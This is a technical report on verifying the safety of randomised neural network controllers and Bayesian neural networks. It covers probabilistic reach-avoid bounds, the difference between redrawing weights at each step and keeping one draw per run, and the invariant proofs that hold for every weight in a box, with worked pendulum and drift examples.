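# Verifying stochastic policies and Bayesian neural network controllers

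## Controllers that act at random and the safety questions asked of them

A neural network controller reads the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a robot arm, and returns an action, such as a motor torque. Most work on proving such controllers safe treats them as fixed functions that always return the same action for the same state. A stochastic policy instead maps the state to a probability distribution over actions and samples one. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, so two draws of the weights can give different actions in the same state. Verification means proving, by mathematics or a computation with guaranteed error bounds, that a system under such a controller stays out of unsafe states or reaches its goal. The founding studies on verifying random controllers date from 2019 to 2023.

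The thing to verify is the closed loop, that is, the controller together with the system it steers, each reacting to the other step after step. If x is the current state and u the action, the next state is

x′ = f(x, u, v)

where f describes the physics and v is environmental noise, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, use this model without v: the policy π turns the state into a distribution π(x), and the controller samples u from it. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, leave v out as well, because the policy's own randomness is what interests them.

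Bacci and Parker mention several reasons to use a controller that acts at random: exploration during training, states that the controller can only partly observe, and opponents in the environment. BNNs are attractive because the spread of their outputs measures uncertainty, indicating how firmly the training data determine the answer. Some recent robot controllers, such as diffusion policies, are random by construction. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes a diffusion policy as starting from a random noise sample and transforming it step by step into a short sequence of actions. The robot carries out the first few actions, and then the policy samples again.

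### Where the randomness enters

An inverted pendulum is enough to show the possibilities. The one here comes from the benchmark set of ARCH, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, whose 2026 round Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. A ball of mass 0.5 sits on a massless beam of length 0.5, with gravity set to 1 and no friction. Write θ for the angle from upright, ω for the angular velocity and T for the torque. With time steps of 0.05 seconds the motion is approximately

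θ′ = θ + 0.05 ω  
ω′ = ω + 0.1 sin θ + 0.4 T + v

In this example, the unsafe states are those in which the beam has dropped below the horizontal, and the run starts at θ = 0.2 and ω = 0 with no environmental noise. A sensible controller then applies a negative torque. The controllers below are invented, and all numbers about them were calculated for this report.

Suppose the controller chooses among three torques, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the network scores them 3, 1 and −1. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The controller therefore applies 0.5, which pushes the pendulum the wrong way, in about one step in sixty. If the torque can take any value, the network can instead output a mean and a standard deviation, say −0.5 and 0.2, and the controller samples the torque from that Gaussian.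 It then pushes the wrong way in about 0.6% of steps, and the torque it samples is unbounded.

Dropout is another source of randomness. It switches off each hidden neuron independently with some fixed probability. Designers normally use it only in training, but a controller can also keep it on during operation. Each random pattern of switched-off neurons, called a mask, then gives its own torque. A network with h hidden neurons has 2^h masks, so only finitely many torques can occur in any given state.

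Finally, the weights themselves can be random. Take the simple controller T = −w₁θ − w₂ω, and let w₁ have a Gaussian distribution with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1. At the start θ = 0.2 and ω = 0, so the torque is −0.2w₁, which is Gaussian with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. The Gaussian policy above has the same torque distribution in this state, but the two controllers can differ in other states. At θ = 0.4, for example, the standard deviation of the Bayesian controller's torque is twice as large. The controller can also keep a weight sample for more than one step. About 1.2% of draws have w₁ below 0.25, which is too weak to overcome gravity near upright. Such a draw does little harm for one step but ruins the run if the controller keeps it.

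### How a Bayesian neural network gets its distribution

Training starts with a prior distribution over the weights and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the data into a posterior. This posterior has no closed form for a neural network, because the network is nonlinear, so practitioners approximate it. Lechner and colleagues list Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and dropout as the usual methods.

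Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and looks for the member closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Bayes by Backprop does this by ordinary gradient descent on the means and variances. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that this doubles the number of learnable parameters, since each weight needs both a mean and a variance. Independent Gaussians make verification easier because the mass of a box of weights (the probability that all weights fall inside given intervals) is then a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities, as Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) show in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*. However, they cannot represent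 weights that vary together, or a posterior with several separate peaks.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo assumes no such family and returns a collection of weight samples. The algorithm treats the weight vector as the position of a particle in a landscape where low ground means high posterior probability. It gives the particle a random push, uses gradients to follow its motion for a while, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples match the true posterior in the long run. This takes a lot of computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) applied the method to modern networks, with full-dataset gradients, by spreading the work over hundreds of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Controllers are far smaller than those networks, but *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that running time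 becomes a burden even for networks slightly deeper than a single layer. The method also gives no formula for the posterior, so the mass of a box has to be estimated by sampling.

Monte Carlo dropout doesn't require a new network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proved in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that ordinary dropout training in effect fits an approximate posterior to a deep Gaussian process, a layered probabilistic model. In this posterior, random columns of the weight matrices are zero. At run time, the user leaves dropout on and sends the same input through the network many times with fresh masks. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures its uncertainty. A controller that acts on a single pass is random, while one that averages a fixed set of passes into one action is deterministic.

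These approximations can be poor. Gillis and Trappenberg note that comparisons with full-dataset Hamiltonian Monte Carlo confirm that methods that need less computation are often far from the reference posterior. This is a serious defect in a forecaster, but it matters less to a safety proof, because the controller draws its weights from the approximation and the proof has to cover those draws. The error does make the controller's spread a less reliable guide to how much uncertainty the data leave.

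### Bound propagation

Most computed guarantees for neural networks rely on bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to produce a range that contains every possible output. Wicker and colleagues extended it to cover ranges of weights as well. The extension is small because a layer multiplies weights by incoming values, and when both lie in intervals, the smallest and largest products occur at one of the four combinations of end points.

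For the pendulum (again, this report's own calculation), let θ lie between 0.1 and 0.3, let w₁ lie between 2 and 3, and keep ω at zero. The product w₁θ lies between 0.2 and 0.9, so the torque lies between −0.9 and −0.2. Adding the gravity term gives a next angular velocity between −0.350 and −0.050. This whole range is negative, so all of the infinitely many controllers in this weight range turn the pendulum back towards upright from every one of these angles.

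The true range is a little narrower, from −0.330 to −0.070. The computed one is wider because the calculation bounded the torque and the gravity term separately, as though θ could be 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. Errors of this sort never make the method unsound, but they can make the computed range too wide to be useful. A range that stays inside the safe region proves safety, but one that extends outside it is inconclusive. Linear bound propagation gives tighter ranges by carrying straight-line bounds through the network instead of plain intervals, though it takes more computation. When that still fails, verifiers use branch-and-bound, which splits the input range into pieces and bounds each piece again. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes running this procedure on tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics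 processor. For BNNs, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same weight-interval technique both to the posterior and to the averaged decision.

In a closed loop, the output range computed at one step becomes part of the input range for the next, so any overestimation in these ranges accumulates. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), this is why tools that propagate reachable sets cannot give guarantees over unbounded time.

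### Two questions, and why the first usually gets a no

A random controller has sure safety if none of its runs ever enters an unsafe state. Lechner and colleagues define a run, or trajectory, as any sequence of states and actions in which each action belongs to the support of π(x), roughly the set of actions the policy could sample. The probabilities of those actions don't affect whether sure safety holds.

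Or one can ask how likely things are to go well. Bacci and Parker work with the probability p_k(x) of failing within k steps from state x. It is 1 if x is already unsafe. Otherwise it is 0 when k = 0, and for larger k

p_k(x) = Σ_u π(x)(u) · p_{k−1}(f(x, u))

where π(x)(u) is the probability of action u, so each action contributes its own probability times the risk that remains after it. The reach-avoid probability, which is the probability of reaching a goal region within the horizon without first entering an unsafe state, obeys the same kind of recursion, with the value 1 in the goal and 0 in the unsafe states. The formula assumes fresh randomness at every step. It also runs over a continuum of states, which no computer can enumerate, so what researchers compute in practice is a sound bound, a number proved to lie on the safe side of the true probability.

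An unaltered random controller usually cannot guarantee that every run is safe. With the three-torque policy, the torques are too weak for any sequence of draws to bring the pendulum's beam below the horizontal within 15 steps, but fifteen wrong pushes in a row can do so by step 16. If the scores stayed as they were, that would happen with a probability of about 10⁻²⁷ (own calculation). Softmax never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so the run is possible and sure safety fails. Better training would lower the probability, but not to zero. The controller is therefore surely safe only for as long as no sequence of torques from the list can bring the beam below the horizontal.

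Gaussian weights are worse because if w₁ can be any real number, so can the torque. Lechner and colleagues observe that BNNs with Gaussian weights typically have unbounded outputs, which makes them "usually unsafe by default". A motor with a maximum torque, or a squashing function on the last layer, would cap the action but would not remove the bad runs, since torques near the harmful extreme would still have positive probability. Dropout has finitely many masks, but they normally include one that switches off every hidden neuron. The torque is then the same in every state, and no constant torque balances a pendulum for long. The exceptions are controllers with a tightly restricted support, such as one that draws from a short stored list of weight samples, where someone could in principle check every combination.

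Lechner and colleagues think sure safety is worth asking about because a guarantee of 99.9% is not enough for an autonomous vehicle if millions of them are on the road. That is a good argument against 99.9%, but it has much less force against a failure probability of 10⁻²⁷, and sure safety does not distinguish between the two. They address the full-support problem by changing the controller. They look for a safe weight set, a set of weights such that every run is safe as long as all draws come from it, and make the controller reject any sample outside it.

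### What the standard tools verify

Tools for verifying closed loops with neural controllers have made real progress, nearly all of it on controllers that are fixed functions. In the 2026 ARCH competition, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks, and every controller was a feedforward network, or a set of them, with fixed weights. None had more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Three of the tools verified the pendulum benchmark with its original trained controller in 0.6 to 4.1 seconds. The fourth, immrax, found a violation because it models the torque as changing continuously instead of staying constant between time steps. Only CORA verified the benchmark in which a pole balances on a cart, and only after its team had shrunk the set of starting states to 40% of its width in each dimension. A spacecraft docking benchmark again went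 unsolved.

These benchmarks do include uncertainty, but as sets without probabilities. The speed equation of a model car contains an error of at most 10⁻⁴, and in an aircraft benchmark the pilot may answer most advisories with any of several accelerations. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) likewise combines a deterministic controller with a bounded set of disturbances. One could verify a random controller with such a tool by treating the controller's action as an unknown member of a set. But a proof of sure safety would require that set to contain the policy's whole support. With softmax or Gaussian sampling, the tool would then have to check whether the plant is safe under nearly any action.

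A subtler mismatch affects policies that pick from a list of actions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot facing an obstacle, where the property to prove is that "forward" never gets the highest score, whatever the sensor noise. If the controller always takes the top-scoring action, this proof guarantees that the robot won't move forward. But a controller that samples through softmax could still choose "forward" almost half the time if it has three actions and "forward" scores just below the top one.

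## What the safety probability means when weights are redrawn or kept

The posterior of a BNN controller does not determine when the controller samples its weights. That schedule has to be chosen separately, and the safety probability depends heavily on the choice. In one example below, the same network with the same posterior is safe in every run, in half of them or in none, depending on the schedule.

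### Three ways to run the same network

Write π_w for the ordinary fixed network that results from a weight vector w, and E_w for the average over the posterior.

A controller that redraws at every step samples a new w, applies the action π_w(x) and throws w away. Let S_k(x) be the probability of staying safe for k more steps from a safe state x. Without environmental noise,

S_k(x) = E_w[ S_{k−1}(f(x, π_w(x))) ]

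with S_0 = 1 in safe states and S_k = 0 in unsafe ones. This is the earlier recursion for the failure probability, turned round to count successes.

With one draw per run, the controller samples w before the first step and keeps it until the end. If s_N(x, w) is the probability that the fixed network π_w stays safe for N steps, the safety probability is

E_w[ s_N(x, w) ]

so the averaging over weights happens once, at the outside, instead of at every step. Without environmental noise s_N is either 0 or 1, and the formula simply gives the mass of the weights that are safe when kept. The two formulas agree for a single step and can differ from the second step on.

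With an averaged decision, the controller combines many weight samples into one action, such as the mean or the most probable choice. If the samples stay fixed or cover the whole posterior, the weights add no randomness to the closed loop, and any risk of failure from a given starting state comes from environmental noise. If the controller instead averages 100 fresh samples at each step, the action is still random, with a tenth of the standard deviation of an action from a single sample.

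### What the main studies assume

In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues redraw the weights at every step, noting in a remark that they "are not kept fixed during each trajectory". Their earlier conference paper, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), lacks the remark but uses the same transition probabilities, which integrate over the posterior at each step. In both papers the BNN is a learned model of the system, and the controller is deterministic. The mathematics would be much the same for a BNN controller, but redrawing is harder to justify for a system model than for a controller, as explained below.

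The 2023 remark describes this practice as common and cites Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*. That paper contains both regimes. One line of its formula for a policy's expected cost integrates over the weights separately at each time step, and the next line integrates over them once for the whole run. The two lines are not equal in general. The algorithm follows the second by sampling a set of weight vectors and simulating a complete run with each. The paper's only precedent for redrawing the weights is therefore the first of those two lines.

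Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, use an averaged decision. Their BNN steers a simulated car from camera images by choosing the steering class to which it assigns the highest probability. They point out that this makes the controller deterministic, so their safety probability concerns traffic, weather and other variation in the simulated world. Weight sampling enters only a separate measure, decision confidence, the probability that a newly sampled network would steer within a set distance of the chosen angle.

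Lechner and colleagues define their policy as sampling weights and then acting, but their proof holds however often the controller samples. It covers every trajectory in which each sampled weight vector lies in a given box around the posterior mean, whether the draws all differ, are all the same, or change occasionally. The proof rests on a set of states that the system cannot leave in a single step under any weight vector in the box, so no sequence of these vectors can take the system out of the set.

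For a controller with one action variable, such as the pendulum's torque, the same proof also covers the mean of the actions produced by weights drawn from the box. The network's output varies continuously with the weights, so the actions it can produce in a given state form an interval. The mean lies in that interval, so some weight vector in the box produces the same action. This argument doesn't work with several action variables.

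### Neither sampling regime is always safer

Suppose that 90% of the posterior mass lies on weights that are always safe, and 10% on weights that crash with probability 0.5 at each step, perhaps because they can handle gusts from only one side. (This example and the next two are invented, and the figures are this report's own calculations.) Over ten steps, a controller that draws its weights once per run is safe with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.900. A controller that redraws its weights at every step avoids a crash with probability 0.95 at each step and 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, over all ten. Over 100 steps, the probability of staying safe is 0.900 with one draw per run and 0.006 with redrawing.

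Jensen's inequality explains the gap. Let s(w) be the probability of surviving one step with weights w, here either 1 or 0.5. The probability of surviving N steps is E_w[s(w)^N] if the controller keeps its draw and (E_w[s(w)])^N if it redraws at every step. Because s^N is convex in s, the first is at least as large as the second. Keeping the draw therefore never lowers the survival probability, provided that the chance of surviving a step depends on the weights alone. A controller that keeps its draw can fail only in the 10% of runs that draw the bad weights, while redrawing eventually exposes every run to them.

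That proviso fails in most control problems, because the risk depends on the state, and the state accumulates the effects of past actions. Take a system that drifts along a line:

x′ = x + u

where the weights fix u at +1 or −1 with equal chance, the start is 0 and any state with |x| of 3 or more is unsafe. A controller that keeps its draw moves in the same direction every time and is unsafe at step three without fail, so over four steps its safety probability is 0. A redrawing controller gets into trouble only if its first three draws agree, which happens with probability 0.25. It cannot first reach the boundary at step four, since after an even number of steps it stands on an even number. Its safety probability is 0.75.

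Redrawing helps at first because independent pushes partly cancel. Ignoring the boundary, the standard deviation of x after N steps is N if the controller keeps its draw but only √N if it redraws. The benefit does not last, because the redrawing controller stays safe for 2k + 1 steps with probability 0.75^k, which is less than one in a million after 100 steps.

In the pendulum from the previous section, feedback makes the benefit of redrawing last longer. If the controller keeps a draw of w₁ that is too weak to overcome gravity, the run fails, but if it redraws, later draws bring the beam back. When the controller redraws, with w₂ fixed at 0.5 and sin θ replaced by θ, the expected square of the angle shrinks towards zero (own calculation).

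Averaging the decisions can also be unsafe. Michelmore and colleagues describe a car with an obstacle in the middle of the road, whose controller gives equal probability to steering left and right. If the controller takes the mean of the two, the car drives straight at the obstacle. Suppose the obstacle is two steps away, the car must be two units off the centre line when it gets there, and half of the weights steer one unit left per step while the other half steer one unit right. A controller that draws its weights once per run always gets past. One that redraws them at every step returns to the centre line and crashes in half of its runs, and one that uses the mean crashes every time. Choosing the most likely class, as the car in the experiments did, avoids this failure, though in a near tie the preferred side could change from one image to the next.

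| Example | One draw per run | Redraw at every step | Mean of the actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gusts, ten steps | 0.900 | 0.599 | depends on the network |
| Drift, four steps | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Obstacle, two steps | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

### What a safe weight set is worth to an unaltered controller

A safe weight set gives a lower bound on the safety probability even without the rejection step that Lechner and colleagues add to the controller. This bound depends on whether the weights are redrawn or kept.

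Let the set have mass m. With one draw per run, the draw lands in the set with probability m, and the run is then safe. Draws outside the set may also be safe, so the safety probability is at least m. With N independent draws per run, all of them land in the set with probability m^N, so the safety probability is at least m^N.

If the safe weight set has mass m = 0.95, the guarantee over 100 steps is 0.95 when the controller keeps one draw of weights throughout, but 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, when it redraws them at every step (own calculation). At the pendulum's 20 steps per second, 100 steps take five seconds. To guarantee 0.99 over that time, a controller that redraws at every step would need m to be about 0.9999. As a rule of thumb, the failure probability over N draws is at most N(1 − m), so keeping the same guarantee over a run ten times as long means cutting the mass outside the safe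 set to a tenth. A controller that redraws only every tenth step makes ten draws in five seconds, so its guarantee is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599.

A controller can be likely to stay safe even when m^N is tiny. This bound counts only the runs in which every draw lands in the safe weight set, but one bad draw among many good ones often does no harm. In the gust example, m is 0.9, so the bound over ten steps is 0.349, while the true value is 0.599. The drift example has no safe weight set, because either weight causes a failure if the controller draws it three times in a row. The bound is therefore 0, but the redrawing controller is safe with probability 0.75.

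The definition of a safe weight set is stricter than necessary for a controller that keeps its draw. Such a controller never mixes weights within a run, so each weight vector in the set only needs to be safe on its own. In the obstacle example, every weight vector meets this condition, so the guarantee is 1. Under the stricter definition, left-steering and right-steering weights cannot belong to the same safe weight set, because alternating between them leads back to the obstacle, and the largest safe weight set has a probability mass of 0.5. A box of weights around the mean could not contain both kinds even under the weaker condition, because it would also contain weights between them that drive straight into the obstacle.

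### Redrawing keeps the state Markov

A process is Markov if its future depends on the past only through the current state. When the weights are redrawn at each step, the weights behind the next action are independent of all earlier ones. The distribution of the next state then depends only on the current state, so the process is Markov. Wicker and colleagues need this property for their backward recursion, which computes the safety probability for k steps from that for k − 1.

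When the controller draws its weights once per run, the run's history is evidence of which weights it drew. In the gust example, the risk of crashing at the first step is 5%. If the run survives five steps, the controller has probably drawn good weights, and the risk at the sixth is only 0.17% (own calculation). Similarly, two pendulums in a gusty room can be in the same state at the same moment, with equal angle and speed, but have different chances of staying safe if one controller's corrections have been firm so far and the other's feeble.

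Adding the weights w to the state x restores the Markov property for the pair (x, w), with w staying the same from step to step. This is rarely practical for verification, because methods that divide the state space into cells would also have to divide the weight space, and even a small controller has hundreds of weights. The exception is a controller that draws from a short stored list of networks, because a verifier can check each one with the standard tools for fixed controllers. If it proves 18 of 20 equally likely networks safe, a run that draws one network and keeps it is safe with a probability of at least 0.9. If the controller redraws its weights at each step, these proofs guarantee nothing beyond the first step, because they don't cover runs that switch between networks.

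### When the posterior describes one fixed system

If the BNN is the controller, the analysis has to match whether the software redraws the weights during a run or keeps them. But if the BNN is a model of the system, as in the two reach-avoid papers, the posterior expresses incomplete knowledge of something fixed, such as the mass of a robot arm. Drawing the weights once per run represents this correctly, because each draw is a guess at the true system, which stays the same for the whole run.

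Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, examine the error that redrawing causes here. They study Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole functions, but a weight posterior also defines such a distribution and the argument carries over. Their simplest example is

x′ = 0.95x + θ + noise

where θ is an unknown offset. They simulated 20,000 trajectories with θ constant within each run and 20,000 with a new θ at each step. The redrawn version had a much smaller spread, although the two have identical one-step predictions. Leaving out the noise term, which is the same in both, the long-run standard deviation of x is 20 times that of θ if θ is constant and 3.2 times if it is redrawn (own calculation). Redrawing in effect treats a fixed unknown as if it were a series of independent gusts.

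Another example has an unknown gain, x′ = (0.95 + θ)x plus noise. Any constant θ above 0.05 makes x grow without limit, but if θ is redrawn at each step, a high value is soon followed by lower ones. Jensen's inequality applies again but has the opposite effect on safety, because the quantity multiplied from step to step is now the size of the deviation rather than the chance of survival.

Hewing and colleagues warn that underestimating uncertainty in this way could lead to failures in safety-critical applications. Suppose that x′ = x + u now describes a system with an unknown constant drift of +1 or −1. A redrawing model gives a safety probability of 0.75, and a sound bound computed for that model could come close to 0.75, but the real system fails at step three whichever drift it has. In the gust example, the redrawing model is instead too pessimistic. So the bounds of Wicker and colleagues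 are sound for the process they define, but not necessarily conservative for one fixed, partly known system.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, planned with an ensemble of five networks and tried both approaches. In one variant, each simulated trajectory switched at random between the networks at every step, and in the other it kept the same network throughout. They prefer the second in principle because it matches a system that doesn't change over time, and because it separates lack of knowledge from real noise. The networks' disagreement about the average outcome measures lack of knowledge, and the variation within each network's predictions measures noise. In their experiments, however, the method of propagating uncertainty made only a minor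 difference to performance. I would not take much reassurance about safety from this, because their planner started afresh from the observed state at every step, which corrects many forecasting errors, and they measured average reward, which is a poor guide to rare failures.

The correct treatment also requires more computation. Exact sampling for Gaussian processes has to condition each new state on all the earlier ones, so computation grows with the cube of the number of steps, compared with linear growth under the independence assumption. Hewing and colleagues propose an approximation that reduces the growth to the square. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, found the same mistaken assumption in earlier work and extended the correction to continuous-time models. A more recent survey, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*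 (2025), still lists long horizons as a difficulty for exact trajectory sampling and reviews approximations that need less computation.

### Exploration methods that hold a draw

Reinforcement learning has used held draws for exploration for years. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions, but a single one seldom leads anywhere new. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a chain of seven states, where the agent starts in the middle and has three steps to reach an end. This is the drift example with the unsafe states turned into goals, so the persistence that leads to failure there helps the agent here. An agent that tosses a coin at each step reaches an end with probability 0.25, while one that tosses it once and keeps moving in that direction always reaches one (own calculation).

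"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" presents an algorithm that trains several estimates of how valuable each action is, picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The paper compares this algorithm with a version that picks again at every step. On long chains of states, only the version that kept its choice learned well.

The theory behind this is posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, which *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) analyses. At the start of each episode, the agent samples one model of its environment from the posterior, works out the best policy for that model and follows it for the whole episode. The guarantees concern regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, not whether the agent avoids particular states. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without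 Episodes*, show why irreversible mistakes are a problem for such guarantees. In their example, the agent chooses between two doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to none, and can't go back. If the agent doesn't know which door leads to the reward, its expected loss is at least half of the achievable reward under any algorithm.

Osband and Van Roy also found that the rule for when to redraw can distort the probabilities. A new sample is distributed according to the agent's belief about the true environment, but the sample in use at a later time may not be. Suppose the reward is always 0 or always 1, with equal chance, and the agent redraws as soon as it receives a reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps if it receives none. A sample that wrongly predicts 0 lasts for one step, while one that wrongly predicts 1 lasts for all 1,000. The same distortion would occur in a BNN controller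 that redraws its weights when it detects trouble, so its safety probability would follow neither of the two formulas given at the start.

Parameter noise is a simpler technique that needs no posterior. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) add Gaussian noise to the policy's weights at the start of each episode and keep the perturbed weights until it ends. The agent therefore acts the same way whenever it returns to the same state, whereas with action noise it would almost certainly act differently. On a simulated running robot, agents with action noise got stuck flipping onto their backs and wriggling forward, and parameter noise let them escape this behavior. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also describes such exploration as usually more consistent, but harder as the number of parameters grows. For their continuous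 control tasks, Plappert and colleagues switched the noise off when they measured performance. Holding one draw of the weights is then a risk during training, and the finished controller is an ordinary fixed network.

Both ideas are still in use. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) perturbs a language model's weights and keeps them fixed while the model writes a whole answer, because independent noise on each word can make a long chain of reasoning incoherent. For robots, *FlashSAC* (2026) uses a method between the two. It samples a noise vector for the actions and holds it for k steps, where k is random, usually small and occasionally large. The counting rule for safe sets also applies to this case. If noise vectors from a set of mass m are safe in any order, and a run uses D of them, the guarantee is the average of m^D over the distribution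 of D.

A held draw also makes a controller act as if there were no uncertainty. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020) points out that a model sampled from the posterior contains no uncertainty about its own parameters, so the best policy for it never takes an action only to gain information. For example, a robot that is uncertain which of two corridors is blocked will pick one and go, even if looking around the corner first would show which one is blocked.

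## Proofs of safety for every weight in a box

Lechner and colleagues prove that a system stays safe for unlimited time as long as the controller draws all its weights from a box around the posterior mean.

If the network has n weights and biases with posterior means μ₁, …, μₙ, the box is

W_ε = [μ₁ − ε, μ₁ + ε] × … × [μₙ − ε, μₙ + ε]

Setting ε = 0 leaves only the mean network, an ordinary fixed controller, while an infinite ε gives the whole BNN. The definition uses the same ε for every weight, but in the experiments ε is a multiple of each weight's posterior standard deviation σ.

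A system with one state variable and one weight shows what the method is looking for (an invented example, with this report's own figures). Let

x′ = 1.2x + u, with u = −wx

so that x grows by 20% per step if the controller does nothing. Runs start with |x| at most 0.5, states with |x| of 1 or more are unsafe, and w is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.4. Each step multiplies x by 1.2 − w, so |x| never grows as long as w stays between 0.2 and 2.2. The largest safe box around the mean is therefore [0.2, 1.8], where ε is 0.8, or 2σ. It leaves out the harmless weights between 1.8 and 2.2 because it has to be symmetric about the mean.

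### Turning a random network into linear constraints

For a neural network, nobody can read off the safe range like this, so Lechner and colleagues hand the problem to a constraint solver. Their networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let h₁, …, h_k be the outputs of one hidden layer and z the input to a neuron in the next. In a fixed network, z is a weighted sum of the outputs plus a bias. Inside the box the weights are unknown too, so the sum contains products of two unknowns, which a linear solver can't handle. The encoding gets rid of the weights by bounding z from both sides:

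Σᵢ (mᵢ − ε)hᵢ + (b − ε) ≤ z ≤ Σᵢ (mᵢ + ε)hᵢ + (b + ε)

Here mᵢ and b are the posterior means of the weights and the bias, which are known numbers, so both bounds are linear in h.

These bounds are correct only if no hᵢ is negative. Take a weight between 1 and 3. If its input is 2, the product lies between 2 and 6, and the smallest weight gives the smallest product. If the input is −2, the product lies between −6 and −2, and now the largest weight gives the smallest product. Hidden layers cause no trouble because a ReLU output is never negative. But the first layer receives the state itself, and a pendulum's angle can have either sign. The encoding therefore splits each input xᵢ into a positive part xᵢ⁺ = max(xᵢ, 0) and a negative part xᵢ⁻ = min(xᵢ, 0), and pairs each part with the correct end of the weight interval:

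Σᵢ [(mᵢ − ε)xᵢ⁺ + (mᵢ + ε)xᵢ⁻] + (b − ε) ≤ z ≤ Σᵢ [(mᵢ + ε)xᵢ⁺ + (mᵢ − ε)xᵢ⁻] + (b + ε)

Although the weights no longer appear in the encoding, it loses no precision, whereas plain interval propagation does. As the weights move continuously from one end of their intervals to the other, the weighted sum passes through every value between the two bounds, so for any z in that range, some weights in the box produce exactly z. Each neuron has its own weights, so the choices for different neurons never conflict. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the constraints have a solution if and only if some network in the box maps some permitted input to an unsafe output.

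The ReLU function is the only remaining nonlinear piece. Adding a variable for each neuron that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise makes everything else linear. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), for which mature solvers exist. This approach requires finite bounds on every neuron's value, so ε must be finite. Lechner and colleagues mention two alternatives, Reluplex for unbounded problems and solvers such as dReal for nonlinear constraints, but both scale less well.

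### From one step to unlimited time

The constraints describe a single pass through the network. To cover runs of any length, the method looks for a safe positive invariant, a set Inv of states with three properties:

- Inv contains every initial state.
- Inv contains no unsafe state.
- For every state x in Inv and every weight vector w in the box, the next state f(x, π_w(x)) is also in Inv.

A short induction shows that this suffices. The run starts in Inv by the first property. If it is in Inv at step t, then by the third property it is also in Inv at step t + 1, whichever weights the controller draws from the box. So it is in Inv at every step, and by the second property it is never unsafe. In the one-weight example, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is such a set for ε = 0.8.

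If every run with weights drawn from the box is safe, an invariant exists, because the set of all states that such runs can reach has the three properties. The difficulty is finding an invariant that a solver can check. For controllers with fixed weights, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker's *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021) presented what they describe as the first method for proving safety over unlimited time, a few months before Lechner and colleagues published their method.

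### Learning the invariant and checking it

Lechner and colleagues represent the invariant by a second neural network g with fixed weights. A state x belongs to the candidate set if g(x) ≥ 0. Training starts from sampled initial states, labelled as inside, and sampled unsafe states, labelled as outside. Training does not guarantee that the set is an invariant, so the solver then searches for counterexamples.

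The solver first searches for a state x in the candidate set and a weight vector in the box that lead to a state x′ outside the set, maximizing g(x) − g(x′) to find the worst violation. If there is none, it searches for an initial state outside the set, then for an unsafe state inside it. Any counterexample goes into the training data, g is retrained, and the checks restart. When all three searches find nothing, the candidate is an invariant and the proof is complete.

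Suppose that in the one-weight example the first candidate is the interval from −0.5 to 0.95. With w = 1.8, the state 0.95 goes to −0.57, which is outside the interval. The training loss multiplies two terms, one that shrinks when g is lower at 0.95 and another that shrinks when g is higher at −0.57, so training can either exclude 0.95 or include −0.57. In this example, cutting the upper end to 0.83 gives an invariant, and so does extending the lower end to −0.57.

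An optional bootstrapping step gives the learner a better starting point. It simulates runs from random states and labels each starting state by whether its run became unsafe. These labels are only estimates, but wrong labels cannot make the proof invalid, because the solver still checks the same three properties.

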